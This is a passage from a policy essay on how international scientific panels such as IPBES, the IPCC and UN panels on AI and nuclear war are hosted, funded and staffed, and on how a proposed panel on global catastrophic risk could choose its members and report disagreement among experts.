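IPBES has its secretariat in Bonn. By most accounts, governments chose the city by vote in 2012, over Nairobi, New Delhi, Paris and Seoul. The UN Environment Programme administers the staff, and Germany provides the offices and about €1 million a year. Other hosts provide support units in kind. Norway has housed one for capacity building and UNESCO one for Indigenous and local knowledge. (These details need checking in the platform's host agreement and budget papers.)

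Because Germany both hosts and helps fund IPBES, it is more important to IPBES than any single country is to the IPCC's secretariat. If a German government lost interest, that could affect both the offices and the budget. There is no evidence that Germany has used this position to influence an assessment, and it deserves some credit for paying reliably for over a decade.

IPBES also seems to have stricter rules on money. By most accounts, its financial procedures bar contributions from steering its work, require the plenary to approve any earmarked gift above $300,000 for one activity, and don't let private contributions exceed public ones. (The wording needs checking in the procedures.) Those rules wouldn't protect IPBES from a funding shortage, which the reported American exit may have worsened. The size of the current shortfall needs to be confirmed in the budget paper for its latest plenary.

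The new panel on chemicals and waste has the least settled arrangements. By most accounts, governments gave its secretariat to the UN Environment Programme and put off choosing a permanent location. The founding document and the report of the first plenary should confirm this. Giving the job to an existing agency avoids an early contest between cities, but it ties the panel to that agency's budget and priorities.

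The UN's AI panel relies on staff from the UN secretariat, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. Its funding reportedly comes from existing UN resources and voluntary gifts, but this needs to be checked against resolution 79/325 and the related budget papers. If the gifts prove significant, the panel should publish who makes them, because AI companies are among the few potential donors that could easily afford its whole budget.

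The International AI Safety Report depends on the British government, which by most accounts pays for it and supplies the secretariat through its AI Security Institute. (The arrangement for the latest edition needs checking.) The chair, Bengio, works in Canada and has the final say over the text, which limits the British staff's influence on it. But Britain could end the report by declining to pay for another edition.

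### Dues, pledges, caps and endowments

The most obvious remedy is to make every member pay. Under assessed dues, governments agree on a budget and each owes a fixed share of it, usually in line with the size of its economy. The UN climate convention works this way. Its members agreed on a core budget of €81.5 million for 2026 and 2027, up 10%, according to Abnett's *Countries agree 10% increase for UN climate budget*. The United States owes 22% and China 20%.

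If the IPCC had used those shares for an average year of business as usual, the United States would have owed about CHF 1.8 million and China about CHF 1.6 million, roughly ninety times the CHF 18,000 China gave in 2024. Using them would be fairer and would give the panel a proper claim to money from each member. It might also lead some of the many governments that seldom attend to leave.

Reporter.gr's *Οι χώρες συμφώνησαν σε αύξηση 10% του προϋπολογισμού του ΟΗΕ*, a Greek report based on Reuters, says that late payments by donors including the United States and China had already forced the convention to cancel some events. Bloomberg Philanthropies, the foundation of the American billionaire Michael Bloomberg, has promised to cover the American share.

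That rescue creates its own dependence. The convention also has a voluntary fund for extra activities. UNFCCC's *Trust Fund for Supplementary Activities* (2026) lists $37 million in gifts up to the end of August, including $12 million from Bloomberg Philanthropies. Four private foundations together gave half of the total. A rule against relying on one government doesn't help much if the convention relies on one foundation instead, even if that foundation is an excellent donor.

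Multi-year pledges are easier to obtain, and both the IPCC's secretariat and its chair have asked for them. France made one in 2018, so the panel knew well in advance about the CHF 1.2 million that France paid each year from 2019 to 2022. The French contribution then fell by about half. A pledge gives a panel time to find another donor, but it is still voluntary, and many parliaments approve spending one year at a time.

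Some people would prefer to cap what any single donor can give. An invented example shows what a cap does. Suppose a panel has a budget of 10 million and one donor provides 30% of it. That donor then leaves. The cap limits each donor to 10% of the original budget, or 1 million:

| Invented panel | Spending before the donor leaves | Spending after | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cap | 10 million | 7 million | 30% |
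| Cap, and other donors fill the gap in advance | 10 million | 9 million | 10% |
| Cap, and nobody fills the gap | 8 million | 7 million | 12.5% |

The cap works well in the second row, but only because other donors have already contributed another 2 million. In the third row, the panel refuses 2 million a year and still ends up with the same 7 million it would have had without a cap. Its income falls by less mainly because it was lower to begin with.

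The IPCC would probably have been in the third row. Capping each contributor at 10% of the panel's 2024 income would have meant refusing about CHF 1 million, nearly all of it from the United States, and few, if any, governments were offering to replace it.

A better version would cap how much of a donor's money the panel spends. The invented panel could accept all 3 million a year, spend 1 million and save 2 million. After four years it would have 8 million in reserve, ignoring interest. If the donor then left, the panel could keep spending 8 million a year for eight more years by drawing 1 million a year from the reserve. It would have to limit its spending to 8 million a year from the start, which would require some restraint from governments that want new reports. The IPCC's savings have unintentionally served this purpose since 2024.

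An endowment, a sum that a panel invests so that it can spend the returns, would protect its independence further, but it would have to be very large. At a return of 4% a year after inflation, covering the IPCC's projected spending of CHF 8.2 million would take about CHF 205 million, more than its trust fund has ever received in total. Covering only the secretariat's CHF 3.2 million would take about CHF 80 million. That is a realistic gift for a large foundation, and it would keep the permanent staff employed while governments argued. Once the money had gone in, the donor could make no further demands, which is an advantage over an annual grant. But a panel with guaranteed income is hard to close if it stops being useful.

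None of these remedies would have helped Calvin much, because her problem was her employer. To avoid this, a panel could pay its co-chairs and their senior staff itself, or sign agreements with universities instead of government agencies. Paying them would cost more than the IPCC can currently afford, and the agreements would require universities that aren't afraid of losing their own federal grants.

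Shared hosting is more practical, and the IPCC already uses it. When the United States cut its contract, the mitigation group still had staff in Malaysia. Two units cost more than one and can duplicate work or disagree, but a single government can't close both if they have separate sources of money. In this case, the United States had also helped fund the Malaysian unit.

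## How to compose a panel on global catastrophic risk

A panel on global catastrophic risk would have to settle its membership, nominations, elections, hosts and funding all at once. Existing proposals settle some of these.

### Two proposals and their gaps

The proposed Intergovernmental Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks (IPGCR) would cover many hazards. Its members would be states, each represented by one delegate who is both a diplomat and a technical expert. The delegates would elect a chair and three vice-chairs, and a five-member board for each working group. Each board would have at least two members from developed economies and at least two from developing ones, and would cover at least three disciplines.

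The working group's board would choose two leaders for each report, one from a developing economy and one from a developed one. For a report on a particular hazard, one leader would be a natural scientist or engineer and the other a social scientist. Unlike at the IPCC, the two leaders would then recruit their own authors, with the board's consent.

Under this plan, governments wouldn't nominate authors, so a ministry couldn't leave out a critic. But two leaders who can choose anyone would probably recruit people they already know, and the plan has no open call to correct for that. It also has no rules on conflicts of interest.

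Governments would regain much of their power at the end, when their delegates vote on the text. They would vote on the findings as a whole, the technical summary by section, and the Summary for Policymakers line by line. Endorsement would require at least 90% support each time, which is easier to reach than consensus. If all 193 UN members voted, it would take 20 to remove a line, so the nine states with nuclear weapons would need 11 allies.

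When delegates vote on a report's topic, the plan counts only those who answer within a month. If the same rule applied to votes on the text, the nine could block a line by themselves whenever fewer than 90 delegates voted.

Under the plan, reports should also include unlikely but important possibilities that fall outside the consensus. The 90% rule makes this difficult, because a sentence describing a minority view would need the support of nearly everyone.

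The plan uses the IPCC's cost, about $4.5 million a year in 2016, as a comparison but includes no budget of its own. Each working group would have five to ten staff, and the developed economies with members on its board would pay for them. This cost might deter smaller rich countries from taking a seat.

Carlson and colleagues describe options for a panel on pandemics without settling on a design. Governments could create it by agreement among themselves, through the UN, or by treaty. Bangladesh and a group of African states tried the treaty route during talks on the World Health Organization's pandemic agreement, but the text that governments adopted in May 2025 no longer included the panel.

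The proposal for a panel on global catastrophic risk calls for a large, globally representative group of scientists and a transparent nomination process. It doesn't specify who would nominate members, who would choose them, or how the panel would get its leaders. According to the proposal, unpaid work keeps out early-career researchers and scientists from poorer countries. Its suggestions include grants to cover part of an author's salary, travel money, and access to journals. It puts the cost of a comparable body at about $7 million a year and suggests that foundations might pay a substantial part. If the panel copied the IPCC's process, its first full report might not appear until the late 2030s.

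Neither proposal includes a plan in case the government that pays the staff stops doing so, as the United States did with the IPCC's mitigation group.

### The 21 people studying nuclear war

The UN's panel on the effects of nuclear war is a working example of a panel on a single hazard. Under its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024), the Secretary-General appoints the 21 members after a public call for nominations, which is open to states, scientific institutions and individuals. The members are volunteers, and the panel relies partly on voluntary contributions. States set the mandate, but the resolution gives them no power to approve the panel's text. Unlike the resolution on the AI panel, it doesn't require members to declare their interests.

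The members chose their own chair, the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto. In *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto* (2025), she told delegates that the panel had split into three groups. One covers the physical effects of nuclear explosions, another the direct harm to people, ecosystems and farming, and the third the knock-on effects on economies and societies. The panel must also say where scientists agree and where they need more research.

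The United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War* lists each member's post. Five of the 21 members work at national institutions in nuclear-armed states: three in the United States, one in Britain and one in China. Two of those institutions, the Los Alamos National Laboratory and the China Academy of Engineering Physics, develop nuclear weapons. Another member, the doctor Masao Tomonaga, survived the bombing of Nagasaki. No member works at a national institution in France, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

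### A few states hold the weapons

Every country emits greenhouse gases, but only nine have nuclear weapons. UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026) reports that there are more than 12,000 warheads and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals expired in February 2026.

The argument about government ownership is different for a nuclear panel than for a climate panel. A climate panel gains something from each government that accepts its findings, since each has emissions to cut. A nuclear panel could persuade 184 governments without persuading any that has nuclear weapons. The nine governments that have them are the ones it most needs to persuade, but they also have the strongest motive to soften the findings, and they keep some of the relevant evidence secret.

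The UN General Assembly created the panel by 136 votes to 3, with 29 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024) describes how the nuclear-armed states had voted in committee a few weeks earlier. France, Russia and Britain opposed the resolution, China supported it, and the other five abstained. (Reaching Critical Will is a disarmament group that campaigned for the panel.)

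In *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*, Britain's ambassador, Riley, said that the international community had long known the facts. It has long known that a nuclear war would be devastating, but researchers still dispute how many people would starve afterwards.

If creating the panel had required consensus, any one of the three opponents could have stopped it. Under a 90% rule, the result would have depended on whether abstentions counted. The resolution won 98% of the votes for and against, but 81% if abstentions are included.

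The politics differ for other hazards, since no state controls an asteroid and a pandemic can start almost anywhere. In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, Rhodes and Kemp (2024) note that the international group that plans asteroid deflection missions admits only those who can contribute to one, which favours states with space agencies. Rhodes and Kemp think this causes fewer problems than unequal representation does for pandemics, partly because any UN member can join the UN's committee on outer space.

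A small technical group may be acceptable for asteroids but not for pandemics, where the panel needs data from many governments. The IPGCR would apply one set of rules to every hazard. It might do better to let the rules vary, although governments would then argue about which rules applied to which hazard. An engineered pathogen, for example, could plausibly count as a health problem or a weapon.

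### A small field in a few countries

Few people describe themselves as working on catastrophic risk, and most of them are Western. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) reports that a search of a large database of academic publications up to 2024 found 455 documents for "existential risk" (a risk of human extinction or permanent collapse) and 131 for "global catastrophic risk".

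Authors in the United States and Britain accounted for 64.8% of the publications and authors elsewhere in Europe for 38.8%. South and Southeast Asia had 3.6%, South America 3.4% and Africa 1.1%. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because a paper with authors in several countries counts for each of them. Sundaram and Mani, who work at a Cambridge centre that explicitly focuses on these risks, found no institution in Asia or Africa with that focus. They conclude that their field lacks diversity.

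Research on global catastrophic risk is also intellectually narrow. Sundaram and Mani write that much of the early work came from philosophy, particularly utilitarian and transhumanist ideas. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term "existential risk", even counted ageing as a global catastrophic risk. By most accounts, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued in 2021 that the field relied too heavily on one set of values and should open up its methods and funding, though this needs checking in the original paper. A panel recruited only from this field would probably share its view of which dangers matter.

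Defenders of the field can reasonably reply that it has already changed. Sundaram and Mani describe a more recent wave of research that draws on many disciplines and studies how failures spread through connected systems. They also mention newer organisations, such as Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a think tank on Latin American perspectives.

Sundaram and Mani searched for academic work in English that used either of two phrases, so their count can miss people with relevant expertise. An epidemiologist in Dakar or a crop scientist in Hyderabad can know a great deal about a possible catastrophe without using either phrase. They call the count crude, and it also leaves out reports and informal online documents, where much of the field's output appears.

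Selectors should therefore look for people who study crop failure or disease, whatever they call themselves. This wouldn't solve the whole problem, because some specialities, such as modelling the smoke from burning cities, really are small and mostly based in rich countries. A panel on many hazards also needs people who can compare them, and most people with practice at that belong to the narrow field.

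A small field makes independent review harder too. If a panel appoints most of the specialists on a subject, the people left to review their work will largely be their former students, co-authors and rivals.

### Judging events that have never happened

Nobody has observed a famine caused by nuclear war, so researchers have to estimate it through a chain of steps: how many weapons explode, how much smoke rises high enough to last, how far the smoke cools the climate, how much food the cooling destroys, and how governments share what remains.

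*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), by a committee of the US National Academies, reviews the environmental part of this chain and reports major uncertainties and gaps in the data at every stage. These uncertainties multiply, so if two experts differ by a factor of three at each of four steps, always in the same direction, their final answers differ by a factor of 81.

The panel's own judgement then becomes a large part of the evidence. Sundaram and Mani list expert elicitation, which means asking specialists for their estimates and combining the answers, among the field's common methods. A panel that used this method would partly be choosing its data when it chose its members.

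The choice of experts may affect the findings of a panel on global catastrophic risk more than it does at the IPCC, where long series of measurements constrain what authors can conclude. No study has tested this, but this difference in evidence suggests that the IPCC is a poor guide to how much selection would matter.

### Forty seats

If the panel has 40 seats, like the UN's AI panel, the simplest way to be fair between regions is to give each of the UN's five regional groups eight. Another rule would distribute seats according to who publishes in the field. The table uses Sundaram and Mani's percentages, scaled down to add up to 100. The last column shows how each rule would distribute 20 seats.

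| | Equal shares | Shares that follow publications | Half by each rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Africa | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Asia-Pacific | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Eastern European and Western groups | 16 | 37 | 26 |

The publication column is rough because Sundaram and Mani's main figures don't separate Eastern from Western Europe and leave out China, Japan, Canada and Australia. Without China and Japan, Asia's count of one seat is too low. Africa's exact share is 0.4 of a seat, rounded up to one.

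Even so, the rules would produce very different panels. Allocating seats by publications would give the United States and Britain 23 seats between them, and it would be very hard to present that panel to the General Assembly as a global one.

Equal shares would give Eastern Europe's 23 states as many seats as Africa's 54. They are also workable only if the panel defines expertise by subject. The narrow field of global catastrophic risk research couldn't fill Africa's eight seats, since Africa accounts for 1.1% of the documents in the search, or about six papers. A search for African experts on drought, Ebola or food markets would produce plenty of good candidates.

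The nuclear panel falls between the two rules. By place of work, 11 of its 21 members are in the Western group, counting Turkey and a UN cancer agency in France. Five are in Asia, three in Latin America, two in Africa and none in Eastern Europe. That gives the two groups in the table's last row 52% of the members. Equal shares would give them 40% and the publication rule 92%. (The UN's list gives posts, not nationalities, so the balance might look different by passport.)

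A panel could also correct an imbalance in its membership by staggering terms. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* reports that all 40 members' terms run until 11 February 2029, so the whole panel could leave on one day. If a third of the seats came up each year, selectors could fill gaps as they noticed them, and new members could learn from people who had already written a report. The drawback would be a contest for seats every year.

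### Famine after a regional nuclear war

Suppose governments ask a panel how many people would be expected to die of famine if India and Pakistan fought a nuclear war. To answer, the panel doesn't have to estimate how likely the war is.

Published estimates of the effects of nuclear war differ widely. By most accounts, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a smaller war would kill about 250 million people and a large one more than two billion. A team at Los Alamos argued in 2018 that much less smoke would rise high enough to cool the climate. (Both studies need checking in the originals.) *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as divided.

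The table shows how four kinds of panel might handle the question. All of it is inference, because no four panels have ever answered the same question.

| | Who would sit | What people would contest | Who would accept the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government nominees, with line-by-line approval | Climate, crop and food specialists whom ministries know, perhaps including Indians and Pakistanis | Naming the two countries; putting a death toll in the summary | Most governments, including nuclear-armed ones that had let the text through |
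| Appointed individuals | Well-known researchers from many regions and disciplines | Members' ties to disarmament groups or weapons laboratories | Most states without nuclear weapons |
| Academy selection | Senior natural scientists | The amount of smoke; whether any single toll is justified | Scientists, and governments that trust their academies |
| State delegations | Government scientists, some from weapons programmes | The number, size and targets of the weapons | The states with seats |

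If governments must approve the summary, India and Pakistan could each delay a sentence about a war between them. They would probably compromise on a summary that mentions "a regional nuclear war" and leaves the death toll to a chapter of the full report. Omitting the countries' names would do little harm by itself, because smoke cools the climate whoever caused it. But the death toll depends on the number and size of the weapons that explode, so readers would learn very little from a summary that gave the toll without the scenario.

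This panel also has the greatest possible reward, because India and Pakistan would find it awkward to dispute a figure that they had approved.

The panel of appointed individuals would be much more likely to publish a figure, but its membership would draw objections like those the existing UN panel could face. One member of the UN panel, Sébastien Philippe of Princeton, also sits on the scientific advisory group of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Reaching Critical Will reports that the advisory group proposed the UN study, and it expects the findings to help the case for abolition. No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty, so a hostile government could call the panel one-sided. A disarmament campaigner could make the same charge because the panel includes members from Los Alamos and the Chinese academy.

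Having members from both sides seems better than neither, provided the panel publishes their interests. Expertise is a separate problem. The panel includes livestock specialists and a supply chain researcher, but none of the listed posts mentions crops or famine. It would need outside help on this question, and its mandate allows it to commission studies.

The US academies' committee had a national mandate, which Ross traces to Congress in 2021. The committee excluded radioactive fallout from its assessment and recommended that American agencies organise systematic comparisons of models. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the academies urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes".

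An international committee of academies would probably answer with a careful account of the smoke and a list of research to fund. That would be scientifically respectable, but a food ministry deciding how much grain to store would still want a numerical estimate.

Acceptance abroad would be harder to win. Rhodes and Kemp say that reviews by academies and research institutes for the biological weapons treaty are important but can lack some of the legitimacy of formal processes. The American committee also launched its report with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The joint launch is not evidence that the agency affected the findings, but few people in Tehran or Moscow would assume that it hadn't.

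State delegations would have the best information but the least freedom to share it. This model is plausible, since India and Pakistan already have seats on the UN's radiation committee. A government scientist might know that a published assumption about her country's weapons is wrong, but she couldn't explain why without revealing a secret, and the other members couldn't check her claim. The delegations could probably agree on how much a given amount of smoke would cool the climate, but probably not on how much smoke a war would produce, and they couldn't estimate a death toll without that figure.

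### Ten estimates and one consensus

Suppose the panel does ask its experts to estimate deaths from the famine, and ten of them give these figures, in millions. The figures are made up for this example.

5, 10, 10, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 300, 1,000

Eight of the ten members' estimates are at or below 50 million deaths, and the median is 25 million, so a group that has to agree on one statement would probably write "tens of millions". Readers would not learn from it that one member expects a billion deaths.

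The average estimate is 148.5 million deaths, almost six times the median, and the two highest estimates account for 88% of it. If the expected number of deaths is what matters, the panel has left most of it out.

The subject could even fall outside the panel's remit if the panel relied on the consensus estimate. Rhodes and Kemp define a global catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly kill 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people. The consensus estimate of "tens of millions" of deaths is far below that threshold, but one expert in ten gives an estimate above it.

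It is better to print all ten estimates, with the main assumption behind each, than to publish only a range of 5 million to 1 billion. The range would include the high estimate but hide how the estimates cluster. For example, the two highest may assume that most of the smoke reaches the upper atmosphere, while the other eight assume that rain washes much of it out. The panel could then tell governments which measurement would narrow the gap.

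The highest estimate may still be wrong. If two experts out of ten hold a view, that doesn't give it a 20% probability, because nobody chose the ten at random. The average is also easy to manipulate. If the most alarmed expert raised her estimate from one billion to two billion, the average would rise by 100 million and the median wouldn't change. A panel should therefore not publish the average alone either.

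The nuclear panel must identify areas of agreement and areas for more research. It could meet that mandate, and avoid all this, with one sentence saying that scientists disagree about smoke. The National Academies describe their own reports of this type as documenting a committee's evidence-based consensus, which also makes a high minority estimate hard to include.

### Mixed designs and what they cost

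A panel doesn't have to copy any one of these models. Four mixtures come up most often, and each has a price.

Governments nominate some candidates and an open call brings in others, so that neither a ministry nor a network of friends controls the list. *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), confirms that the nuclear panel's members came through both routes.

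Sorting the applications from an open call takes staff time, as it did with the AI panel's 2,600 candidates. A bigger problem is that the open call may have little effect on who is chosen. The UN hasn't said which of the 21 members were nominated by governments, so outsiders can't tell whether the call made any difference. Listing the nominator beside each member's name, as IPBES has done, would let them check, though it might also mark some members as their government's choice from the start.

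**States approve the mandate but not the text.** The General Assembly did roughly this for the nuclear panel. It prevents governments from deleting findings they dislike, but they can still keep a question out of the mandate. The resolution covers the effects and consequences of a nuclear war, but not its likelihood. The sponsors may have thought that nobody could estimate the likelihood, or that including it would lose them votes. A panel on several catastrophic risks would need to discuss likelihood, because otherwise it couldn't say whether governments should worry more about a pandemic or a volcano.

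Governments may also pay less attention to a text they haven't approved. Carlson and colleagues give some evidence for this from the workshop reports that the IPCC and IPBES sometimes produce. The synopses of these reports come out faster without government approval, but they also lack governments' endorsement and sometimes get less attention. A panel might regain some of that attention by letting any state attach a signed comment, much like the dissenting footnotes in Morse, Trager and Lall's proposal for AI.

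**Published dissent.** Printing all ten estimates would make the report longer and harder to quote. A government that wanted to do nothing would cite the estimate of 5 million, and a campaign group would cite the billion. Naming the experts would discourage exaggeration, but one from a nuclear-armed state might lower her estimate to avoid trouble at home. Numbering the estimates and printing the reasoning without names seems the better compromise for this subject, although in a field this small, colleagues would guess who wrote what.

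A 10% cap on each donor's share of a $7 million budget would limit each donor to $700,000 and require at least ten donors. Few of the IPCC's donors give that much in a year. The cap would be especially hard to meet here because, by most accounts, a few foundations pay for much of the research on catastrophic risk, though their share needs checking in their grant records. These foundations are the most likely donors and the ones whose influence a cap ought to limit. A panel that enforced the cap strictly might have to start with half its planned staff.

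If a panel both recruited its members through an open call and had full control of its text, the nuclear-armed states would have very little influence over it, and so little reason to give it their data. The resolution encourages states to provide information but doesn't require it.

A panel could let government scientists submit evidence without making them members. The members would publish each submission, say whether they could verify it, and show how their estimate would change if it were true. Suppose a weapons laboratory claims that its secret models predict only a fifth of the usual amount of smoke. The panel could publish its estimated death toll with and without that claim. A state might submit a misleading figure that suits its interests, and the panel would have to spend time on claims it couldn't check. But readers would at least see how much of the disagreement rested on evidence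 that only one government had seen.
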